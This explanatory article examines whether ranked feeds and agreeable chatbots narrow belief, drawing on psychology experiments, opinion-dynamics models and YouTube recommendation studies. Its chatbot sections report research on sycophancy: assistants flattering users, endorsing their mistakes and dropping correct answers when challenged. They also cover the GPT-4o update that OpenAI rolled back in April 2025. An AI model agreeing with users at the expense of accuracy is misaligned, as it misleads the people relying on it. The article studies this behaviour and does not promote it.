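# Confirmation bias in recommender feeds and chatbots: does repeated agreement narrow belief?

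## Confirmation bias, ranked feeds and agreeable chatbots

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. Psychologists were studying it by the 1960s, decades before people got their news from personalized feeds or took their questions to chatbots. Both technologies can reduce how much disagreement a person encounters. A ranked feed shows more of whatever held the person's attention before, and a chatbot tends to agree with what the person types. The evidence conflicts on whether this changes what people believe.

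Suppose a woman named Ruth has slept badly for a month and suspects that the Wi-Fi router beside her bed is the cause. The belief is doubtful, and she isn't sure of it. She watches a video about router radiation to the end. Over the following week, her video app offers her several more, and she watches most of them. Then she asks a chatbot why Wi-Fi ruins sleep and gets a fluent paragraph of reasons. Without anyone necessarily trying to mislead her, Ruth now has what look like seven or eight sources on her side and has heard from nobody who disagrees.

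### Search, interpretation and memory

Ruth causes some of this herself. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) follows the usual division of confirmation bias into how people seek, interpret and recall information.

Ruth's searching is lopsided in two ways. She picks videos whose titles suggest they will agree with her, a habit psychologists call selective exposure. She also checks her theory by thinking back over the nights when the router was on, and finds plenty of bad ones, but she doesn't ask how she slept when it was off. Testing a hypothesis only on cases where it predicts a "yes" is called a positive test strategy, and is best known from Peter Wason's 1960 number task. Her theory also seems better supported than it is because she remembers the bad nights beside the router and forgets the good ones.

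The most famous experiment on confirmation bias tests how people interpret evidence. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so that a real difference in quality could not explain the ratings. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points better. This tendency to judge evidence for one's own view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it is called biased assimilation.

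The students received each study in stages. At first they saw only a card with the result, and both camps moved in the same direction. The pro-deterrence result shifted supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards capital punishment, and the opposite result moved both groups away from it. The students then read the methods, the published criticisms and the replies to them. Opponents now had more detail to find fault with, and they reported that the pro-deterrence study had left them more opposed than before. By the end of the session, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. Lord and colleagues took this as a sign that mixed evidence drives opposed camps apart.

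That last conclusion has not held up well. All 48 students read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and the students themselves estimated how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that actual shifts from a moderate to a more extreme position do happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments and found no backlash. One reused the 1979 materials, and the 118 people who read the original mixture of evidence gave the same lopsided ratings as the Stanford students. But when the amount of evidence and the side it favored were randomly assigned, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

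So people can judge an unwelcome study harshly and still shift their beliefs slightly toward its findings. This matters for feeds and chatbots because, if contrary evidence usually moves people somewhat, a system that hides it prevents that shift. Hiding it would do no harm, and might even do some good, if contrary evidence only ever hardened people's existing beliefs.

Repetition can also raise belief without confirmation bias. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino described what is now called the illusory truth effect. They asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true in three sessions two weeks apart, and repeated some of the statements in every session. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false. The common explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for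 a sign of truth. Even if Ruth's sixth video adds no facts to the first, its claims will sound more believable to her. The same would happen, to some degree, to a neighbour with no opinion about routers. A rise in belief after a week of similar videos is therefore weak evidence of confirmation bias, since repetition alone could have produced it.

### How a feed comes to repeat itself

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicted engagement, such as clicks, minutes watched, likes and comments. Platforms differ in the details and keep many of them private, but the general procedure is well known. The software first picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates out of millions of items, drawing on accounts the user follows, topics the user has watched and items that similar users liked. A model then estimates how likely the user is to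 click on each candidate, keep watching it or reply to it. The software combines these estimates into one score per candidate and sorts the list by score. Whatever the user does next is added to the data for the next round of predictions.

In this example with made-up numbers, Ruth's app ranks videos by expected watch time. The model predicts a 30% chance that she will open another router video and watch for eight minutes, so the video scores 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A cooking clip scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a sleep doctor's explanation of why routers are harmless scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If the screen has room for only two videos, the doctor's is left out. The predictions are based only on Ruth's behaviour, and the score doesn't directly account for her opinions or for whether a video is true. Because the app never shows her the doctor's video, it collects no data on whether she would have watched it.

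That missing evidence is one reason researchers separate exposure, meaning what a person is shown or told, from preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in their survey of the field, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, because a click records a choice among items the system had already chosen. Experimenters sometimes change only the order of the platform's candidate items, a technique called reranking.

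Two popular terms, "filter bubble" and "echo chamber", describe where this might lead. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, coined "filter bubble" and made it famous with a 2011 book of that name. He wrote that personalisation creates "a unique universe of information" for each person and that the bubble "tends to dramatically amplify confirmation bias". From here on, "filter bubble" means a narrowed range of content produced by personalised selection. "Echo chamber" is an older and broader term for a setting in which a person hears mostly views like their own, whether by choice, through contacts or through software. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein did much to popularise it for life online, beginning with *Republic.com* in 2001. If Ruth joined a forum for people who sleep badly near routers, and it showed every post in chronological order, she would be in an echo chamber but not a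 filter bubble.

Researchers have used these terms more loosely. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, examined 40 empirical studies and found that "filter bubble" referred to three different things: narrow recommendations, narrowing behaviour by users, and preferences that grow stronger over time. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "the filter bubble" without contradicting each other. Some scholars would drop both metaphors. *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, a 2023 paper, argues that very few people get caught in either, and that studies of a single platform mislead because hardly anyone relies on just one. Ruth, for example, talks to colleagues and may well see a doctor. This is a fair objection to the idea of sealed bubbles, but it has less force against the more modest claim that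 a feed can tilt the mix of what a person sees on one subject.

### Why chatbots agree

The chatbot's part in Ruth's story has a different origin, sycophancy, which in this field means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. In ordinary English, the word implies a flatterer with something to gain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that this assumed motive makes the word an awkward fit for software. They also count five ways researchers measure sycophancy, none of which assesses whether users perceive the answers as sycophantic.

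Training explains much of why chatbots tend to agree with users. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to turn it into an assistant. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which scores answers. They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters even mildly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns that preference too.

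Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a mild taste becomes a strong habit. In the standard version, the reward model assigns each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), chosen so that

P(rater prefers *y* to *y*′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)))

The optimiser then pushes the average score up, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

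new probability of *y* ∝ original probability of *y* × e^(β·*r*(*x*, *y*))

where β stands for how hard the optimisation pushes. Suppose that raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time, that the model originally endorses such mistakes in 40% of its answers, and that answers differ in no other way. The gap in score is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β = 1 the odds of agreement go up by half and the model agrees 50% of the time. With β = 3 it agrees 69% of the time, more often than the raters themselves chose agreement. The general rule is that agreement grows whenever the agreeing answers have the higher average value of e^(β·*r*). A model that almost never endorsed the mistake in the first place barely moves, because there are so few agreeing answers to promote.

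Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40%. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the best-scoring one, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others.

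Earlier work from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, examined what raters prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared and used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though the effect of any one feature was small, at most about six percentage points. Raters also tended to favour more truthful answers.

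They also tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for LLaMA 2 and least for GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but tests of later ones still found frequent agreement with users. Iyer (2025) summarises several of these tests in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*.

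Sharma and colleagues could not show that preference training explains all sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and although reinforcement learning made some kinds more common, picking the best of several answers with Claude 2's preference model made other kinds rarer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly explained these results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from the raw text predictor to the released assistant. The raw models already leaned towards an answer that somebody in the prompt had put forward, and leaned further when that person was a professor. But they largely kept their answers when someone objected without giving a reason, whereas every later version gave way more often than the raw model it came from. If this carries over to larger systems,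 Ruth's loaded question and her later "are you sure?" set off tendencies with different origins, and changing how raters are rewarded or instructed might reduce the second more than the first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One public failure of preference training involved GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out a new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in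 GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they press these buttons, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the prompt.

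The company's checks missed the problem for a related reason. Its automated test results looked fine, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are poor ways to detect a model that people like too much. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

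This is OpenAI's own account, written within days, and it does not isolate the effect of any single change. The incident is good evidence that a change in training can alter what very many people read from one day to the next. But the account does not measure what users came to believe, so we cannot tell from it whether Ruth would have ended that weekend more convinced if she had been asking about her router.

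### Selecting and composing

A feed can only select from existing items, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer based on the user's wording. Someone made the router video for an audience, and thousands of other people can watch it, complain about it or post a reply. Ruth asked the chatbot *why* Wi-Fi ruins sleep, and the most likely response to such a question is a list of reasons. Du argues that this can compound over a long exchange because the model treats earlier turns as context, so a premise left unchallenged in the first answer helps shape the fifth. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. At its worst, the process might become a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

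A feed that has stopped showing Ruth the sleep doctor gives her no sign that the doctor exists, whereas a chatbot will usually produce the case against her theory within seconds if she thinks to ask. For researchers, the difference between feeds and chatbots is mostly a practical problem. They can list and count the videos in a feed, but each chatbot conversation is private and different, so laboratory studies often instruct the model in advance to agree or disagree.

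The worry about both technologies is that the system affects what people see (exposure), which affects what they believe and then how they act. A company or an experimenter can change the system, but the change may not alter exposure, and altered exposure may not alter belief. Researchers need more than one measure of belief. Attitude extremity is how far a view lies from the midpoint of a scale, and certainty is how sure the person is of it. Ruth could stay at 5 out of 7 on the dangers of routers and become surer. In politics, researchers often measure affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other, which can widen while opinions on policy stay the same. When a study includes people who start with opposite leanings, researchers can also measure whether they end closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence).

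Action comes last, and studies measure it least often. Ruth might move the router into the hall, which would do her no harm. She might also decide that the router explains everything and put off seeing a doctor about her sleep.

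## A mathematical model of one reader and one news feed

In Ruth's week of router videos, her own choices and the app's learning are hard to separate. In a mathematical model, researchers can switch each one on or off. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, built one of the simplest such models, with one reader, one issue and a feed whose only information about the reader is clicks. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) uses this model as a baseline for larger ones.

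### The three rules

The reader's opinion at step *t* is a number *o*(*t*) between −1 and 1. For Ruth, let 1 mean that she is certain the router ruins her sleep, and −1 that she is certain it is harmless. At each step the feed shows her one article, whose position *p*(*t*) is either +1 or −1, with nothing in between. Her opinion then becomes

*o*(*t*+1) = α·*o*(0) + β·*o*(*t*) + γ·*p*(*t*)

Here *o*(0) is her opinion at the start, which Rossi and colleagues call her prejudice and which keeps influencing her later opinions. The weights α, β and γ set how much the prejudice, the current opinion and the new article count. None is negative and they add up to 1, so the new opinion is a weighted average of the three.

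The second rule gives the chance that she clicks:

P(click) = ½ + ½·*o*(*t*)·*p*(*t*)

When her opinion is 0.30, the reader clicks 65% of the articles that agree with her and 35% of those that oppose her. When her opinion is 1, she clicks every article that agrees with her and no others.

The third rule determines which side the feed shows. The feed counts how many articles it has shown from each side (*r*₊ and *r*₋) and how many of those she clicked (*a*₊ and *a*₋). In the first two steps, it shows one article from each side in random order, so that there are two click rates to compare, *a*₊/*r*₊ and *a*₋/*r*₋. After that, it shows an article from the side with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it picks a side at random. When ε is 0.05, one article in twenty comes from the side with the lower click rate. When ε is 0.5,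 her clicks don't affect which side the feed shows.

Clicking on an article has no direct effect on Ruth's opinion in this model. Her opinion moves towards the headline's position whether or not she opens the article, even when she disagrees with it. Rossi and colleagues deliberately gave their reader selective exposure but no biased assimilation, so her bias can affect her opinion only through the feed. They call this choice conservative because a reader influenced only by the articles she opened would end up even more biased.

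### Eight rounds by hand

The weights α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15 come from the paper's simulations, as does ε = 0.05 for the learning feed. Ruth's opinion starts at 0.30. The articles and clicks below are an invented example of one plausible run. In the first round, an agreeing article moves her opinion to 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405.

| Round | Learning feed: article | Chance of click | Clicked? | Opinion after | Random feed: article | Chance of click | Opinion after |
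|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 65% | yes | 0.405 | +1 | 65% | 0.405 |
| 2 | −1 | 30% | no | 0.179 | −1 | 30% | 0.179 |
| 3 | +1 | 59% | no | 0.320 | −1 | 41% | 0.020 |
| 4 | +1 | 66% | yes | 0.419 | +1 | 51% | 0.209 |
| 5 | +1 | 71% | yes | 0.488 | −1 | 40% | 0.041 |
| 6 | +1 | 74% | no | 0.537 | +1 | 52% | 0.224 |
| 7 | +1 | 77% | yes | 0.571 | +1 | 61% | 0.352 |
| 8 | +1 | 79% | yes | 0.595 | −1 | 32% | 0.141 |

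After two rounds, the learning feed has shown Ruth one article supporting the router theory, which she clicked, and one opposing it, which she didn't. The feed now favours supporting articles, and the chance that the next six all support the theory is about 74%. As Ruth's opinion of the theory rises, she becomes more likely to click these articles, which keeps the feed favouring them. Under the random feed, her opinion fluctuates around a low average.

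Over the long run, if the feed settles on the agreeing side, her expected opinion is

(α·*o*(0) + γ·(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

which comes to 0.60, twice her starting value. With random articles it is 0.15, milder than where she began, because a balanced stream pulls her towards the middle while her prejudice pulls her back.

The feed can also settle on the other side. Early clicks are partly luck, and in about 13% of runs with these numbers, the first two rounds produce a click on the opposing article and none on the agreeing one. Later clicks often correct this. If they don't, Ruth's expected opinion ends at −0.30, which means that a feed that learned from her clicks has led her to lean against her own theory. With these weights, both outcomes are possible for any starting opinion between −0.9 and 0.9. Most of the paper's simulated readers became more extreme, some of them on the side they had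 started against.

### What randomness costs

Raising ε brings Ruth more opposing articles and the platform fewer clicks. For a feed that has settled on her side, the formulas of Rossi and colleagues give these long-run values:

| ε | Ruth's expected opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 63.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 54.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 50% |

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 removes a third of the feed's effect on her opinion, measured against the random feed, and half of the extra clicks. The clicks fall faster because the drift is proportional to 1 − 2ε, whereas the extra clicks also depend on (1 − 2ε)². With more randomness, the reader sees fewer articles she agrees with, and because her opinion is milder, she is also less likely to click on them. The platform therefore loses more clicks from the first small increase in randomness than from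 later ones of the same size, which is a problem for anyone hoping that companies will add a little voluntarily.

In the model, a platform can also profit from extreme opinions without intending to produce them. The feed cannot observe the reader's opinion, *o*(*t*), and only compares two click rates, but a reader with an opinion of 0.60 clicks more than one with an opinion of 0.15.

### Bias in how the reader weighs evidence

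Rossi and colleagues adapted their click rule from Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, whose main model puts the bias somewhere else. Their reader meets all the evidence and weighs it unfairly, as the students of Lord and colleagues did with the death-penalty studies. Opinions now run from 0 to 1. For one person facing a fixed set of sources, the rule is

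*x*(*t*+1) = (*w*·*x* + *x*^*b*·*s*) / (*w* + *x*^*b*·*s* + (1 − *x*)^*b*·(1 − *s*))

where *x* is the person's present opinion, *w* the weight on that opinion, and *s* the average position of the sources. The bias parameter *b* sets how strongly the person favours agreeable evidence. Support for the "1" side is multiplied by *x*^*b* and support for the "0" side by (1 − *x*)^*b*. When *b* is 0 both factors equal 1, and the rule becomes a plain weighted average.

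Ruth starts at 0.60, with evenly split sources (*s* = 0.5) and *w* = 1. If *b* is 0, she moves to 0.55, closer to the balance of the evidence. If *b* is 1, she stays at 0.60. If *b* is 2, she moves to 0.62, and more of the same balanced evidence eventually takes her to 1. When *b* is above 1, there is a tipping point, and a reader past it may grow more convinced even when most of the evidence points the other way. With *b* = 2 and sources that lean 70% against the router theory, the tipping point is 0.70, so a reader at 0.75 would grow more convinced of the theory.

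Dandekar and colleagues then connected people to each other. Suppose two equal groups start at 0.60 and 0.40, their members have four times as many contacts inside their group as outside it, and everyone relies entirely on their contacts' opinions (*w* = 0). The contacts of someone in the first group average 0.56. With *b* = 0, the first group moves to 0.56 and the second to 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so having similar friends slows the groups' approach but never drives them apart. The paper proves that under plain averaging, the total disagreement between connected people cannot grow, however like-minded their contacts are.

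With *b* = 1, the same contacts move the first group to about 0.66 and the second to 0.34. The gap widens to 0.31 and keeps widening until the groups reach 1 and 0. This happens whenever *b* is at least 1. With somewhat weaker bias, the groups keep disagreeing but don't reach the extremes. Below a threshold (0.4 in this example), they meet in the middle.

Banisch and Shamon (2022) argue in *Biased processing and opinion polarization* that this result depends on treating influence as averaging. It therefore doesn't prove that echo chambers are harmless to unbiased people. In other models, people exchange arguments. Two friends who mildly favour the same side may each know an argument the other hasn't heard, so after they talk, both have more reasons for their view and become more extreme, even if neither is biased. Ruth's week looks more like this, since each new video may give her a new reason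 to distrust the router. Dandekar and colleagues themselves found an exception when they analysed three simplified book recommenders. Two of them polarized only biased readers, but the third, which always offered the best-scoring book, polarized readers who were equally willing to accept books from either side.

The two models imply different remedies. A more random feed moderates Ruth if her bias is in what she clicks. But if her bias is in how she weighs evidence, and *b* is above 1, even a perfectly balanced feed pushes her towards an extreme.

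### From one reader to many

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, kept the opinion equation of Rossi and colleagues but gave each of many readers their own recommendations and let content take any position. They found that changes in individuals often did not show up in the population as a whole. In their clearest example, the feed gives each reader one random item and then repeats that position forever. If readers have no lasting attachment to their first opinion (α = 0), each ends at the position of their item. If the items also have the same distribution as the initial opinions, the final distribution of opinions is identical to the initial one, yet the average squared change per person is 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of opinions. For example, Ruth could go from 0.6 to −0.6 while a colleague went the other way, and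 a poll would show no change.

The feed in that example never learns from its users, so the changes in opinion come from arbitrary content, not confirmation bias. In simulations with a feed that did learn, the mismatch between individual and population change persisted when α was small and faded as α grew. Still, a stable poll is poor evidence that a feed did not change its users' opinions. Researchers need to follow the same people over time, and even a controlled experiment can miss shifts in opposite directions if it compares only group averages.

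Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, tried to make the feed more like TikTok's. They simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps and ran each setting 50 times. Users could like an item, dislike it or do neither, and they watched an item for longer if it agreed more strongly with their views. The feed recommended items based on each user's past likes and watch time, and on how popular each item was among all users.

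Their most useful experiment varied the number of positions that content could take. When content could take only the two extremes, as in the model of Rossi and colleagues, the population split into two opposed camps. Adding a neutral option was enough to reverse this. Polarization fell with three to nine evenly spaced positions, and opinions hardly changed with eleven or more, since nearly everyone could find content close to what they already thought. So part of the drift in Ruth's worked example occurs because every article is as extreme as possible.

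It is only part of the explanation. With 21 positions available and very strong personalization, a mostly neutral population still moved away from neutral, and its average squared opinion rose by about 69%. A population that was already divided moved slightly closer together under the same feed. Davidson and Ye also found that giving popularity more weight than personal engagement reduced polarization, because a single neutral item tended to go viral and everyone saw it. That result may not apply to politics, since it depends on the viral item being mild.

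Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, put the strength of the bias under direct control in what they call the Confirmation-Aware Social Dynamic Model. It describes users by their tastes across categories of items and has no opinions in the usual sense. Leaving aside a term for general leniency, the chance that a user responds well to an item is

(1 + *m*)^*q* / ((1 + *m*)^*q* + (1 − *m*)^*q*)

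where *m* is the match between item and user, from −1 to 1, and *q* is the strength of confirmation bias. With *q* = 1 this is exactly the click rule of Rossi and colleagues, and a match of 0.30 gives 65%. Tang and colleagues ran most of their simulations at *q* = 5, where the same match gives 96%.

They took starting tastes from ratings on two consumer-review sites, Ciao and Epinions, and simulated everything after that. The variety of categories in people's recommendations fell over time, and fell further when the bias was stronger or the feed more personalized. Reordering the list to favour variety helped. On Ciao, it raised their measure of variety by 15% and lowered the match with users' tastes by under 1%. The model tracks only tastes and recommendations, so these findings are about exposure and don't show what anyone came to believe.

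The paper also describes the loss of variety as inevitable, which is too strong. The proof covers only the case with no leniency and no influence from friends, and it approximates the model's curves with straight lines. The approximation works when the bias and the match are small. But at *q* = 5 and a match of 0.30, it gives a gap of 1.5 between the chances of a good and a bad response, and no such gap can exceed 1.

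### Which assumptions hold up in people

The click rule is right in direction, since people do tend to choose agreeable sources, but its straight-line form comes from Dandekar and colleagues' definition of a biased user, not from click data. The opinion rule has weaker support. Guess and Coppock's experiments support its direction, because people on both sides moved towards the evidence they read. But in the worked example, one headline moves Ruth's opinion 15% of the remaining distance to certainty, which is far more than anyone should expect.

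If α and γ both fall to 0.015 and β rises to 0.97, Ruth still ends at 0.60, but takes about ten times as long to get there. The endpoint depends on the ratio of γ to α, which is how strongly the feed pulls compared with her original conviction. None of these papers measures that ratio in real users. The model also leaves out friends, doctors and every other source, which would reduce the feed's share of influence.

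The rule is also odd because articles further from Ruth's opinion change it more. When her opinion is 0.30, an opposing headline moves it by 0.195 and an agreeing one by 0.105. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) instead uses a rule in which a recommendation has less influence the further it is from the reader's opinion, which is closer to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias.

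Biased assimilation is well established and has better support from experiments, but it is uncertain whether it is strong enough to polarize people. In a 2017 survey experiment used by Banisch and Shamon, 1,078 people in Germany each rated seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity, and stated their attitudes before and after. People rated arguments on their own side as more persuasive. Banisch and Shamon then estimated the strength of this bias by fitting their own model to the data. Like the model by Dandekar and colleagues, it has a critical value of bias above which balanced arguments make attitudes more extreme. The estimates were below that value for gas and biomass and above it for coal, solar and wind power. But these estimates depend on the fitted model, the participants were volunteers, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment had found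 no evidence that attitudes became more extreme.

The models of opinion described so far all assume that contrary content attracts people at least a little. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulated what happens if very distant views repel them instead. This reversed the ranking of feeds. A feed that ignored opinions drove people to the extremes, and a feed of like-minded content polarized them most slowly because it kept the two camps apart. Araújo notes that controlled laboratory experiments find little evidence of such repulsion. *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020) did find that a significant share of the larger opinion changes among real users were away from their friends' views, but the data are observational, so other causes could explain some of the movement.

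A field test of the closed-loop model would raise ε for some users and leave it unchanged for others, which is roughly what the later experiment with random posts did. With the weights used here, Ruth's expected opinion should fall from 0.60 to 0.15, with most of the drop within ten articles. If people in such a test saw far more contrary content and their opinions didn't change over many weeks, that would be evidence against the opinion rule, unless γ is very small compared with α. The click rule and the feed's rule could both still be correct, because they only describe what people choose and what they are shown.

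## Experiments with slanted video recommendations on YouTube

The closed-loop model predicts that changing a feed will change its reader's opinion. To test this on people, researchers have to control what a recommender shows, which outsiders can't do on YouTube. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore built their own video site for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The site looked and worked much like YouTube, and it offered real YouTube videos along with YouTube's own suggestions for them. The researchers ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans, recruited between June 2021 and 2024.

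The first experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. In all but the last experiment, participants began with a survey, and the researchers used the answers to divide them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. About a week later, participants watched an opening video, called the seed, on the site. Liberals got a liberal seed, conservatives got a conservative one, and moderates got one or the other at random. The site then offered four more videos on the same issue. Participants picked one, watched at least 30 seconds of it, and got four new suggestions, up to a total of five videos. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and a second survey followed immediately.

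The researchers varied the list of suggested videos. A balanced list had two videos on the same side as the one the participant had just watched and two on the other side, while a slanted list had three on the same side and one on the other. The slant always matched the side of the last video watched, so a liberal who picked the one conservative video on a slanted list would next see three conservative suggestions.

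### What people watched

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with participants given balanced lists, liberals given slanted lists chose a mix of videos that was 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives given slanted lists chose a mix that was 12 points less liberal.

People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points. A slanted list is 75% one-sided, but a single pick from the other side reverses the slant. A random picker therefore has a 75% chance of staying on the seed's side at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. These average 62%, about 12 points above an even split. The conservatives' shift was about what the change in recommendations would produce by itself, and the liberals' shift was half of that.

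Participants showed some selective exposure. Liberals and conservatives watched videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random picking would give, whichever kind of list they had. Their real preference may be stronger, because people can only choose their own side if they recognise it. In a separate test, participants guessed a video's leaning from the suggestion page better than chance, but liberal videos about gun control were especially hard to identify.

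The lists also affected how long some moderates watched. In the third experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer on average when the lists were slanted. In the first experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less on average when the lists were slanted. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these "moderates" leaned liberal and disliked getting one conservative video after another.

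### What they believed afterwards

The researchers averaged the survey answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. If 16% of participants moved one step on every five-point question, the average index would shift by 0.04.

Most comparisons between slanted and balanced lists showed no detectable difference in attitudes. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which recruited participants through the polling company YouGov. Conservatives with slanted lists ended 0.03 further to the right than conservatives with balanced lists, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 further to the right. The slanted lists had no detectable effect on affective polarization or on trust in the media. Because the researchers analysed the three political groups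 separately, a leftward shift among liberals could not cancel a rightward shift among conservatives.

Nobody knows whether the two exceptions lasted a week, because they appeared in the third experiment, which had no survey a week later. The first two experiments did have one, according to an earlier working paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. The researchers did not analyse that survey because they had found no substantial effects immediately after viewing.

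Liu and colleagues cite the effect of the seed video as evidence that their survey was sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The estimated effects of the seed were up to two or three times the smallest effect of the lists that the design could detect.

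This shows that the survey could detect a change of opinion, but changing the seed also altered what people saw much more than changing the lists did. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 points is a quarter to half of one video. Swapping the seed replaces the first video and, for someone picking at random from slanted lists, nearly one more after it. If every video had the same influence, the effect of the lists would be about a quarter of the effect of the seed, which is too small for these experiments to detect. The result is good evidence that a moderate tilt in the suggestions does little in one sitting, but much weaker evidence that the videos themselves don't persuade anyone.

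The 1,032 participants in the fourth experiment could not choose their videos. They watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, much as they would with autoplay, and the videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This tested the "rabbit hole" idea that a recommender leads people to ever more extreme material. The sequences that became more extreme had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with the constant ones, though moderates' views did depend modestly on which side's videos they watched. The researchers had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences themselves because, in the data they collected from YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate suggestions.

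### Separating a viewer's taste from the algorithm's push

The suggestions on this site came from YouTube's general list for each video and did not reflect anyone's viewing history. To study personalised suggestions, researchers use sock puppets, which are automated browsers or accounts that watch chosen videos and record what YouTube suggests next. Sock puppets have no opinions, so these audits can only measure exposure.

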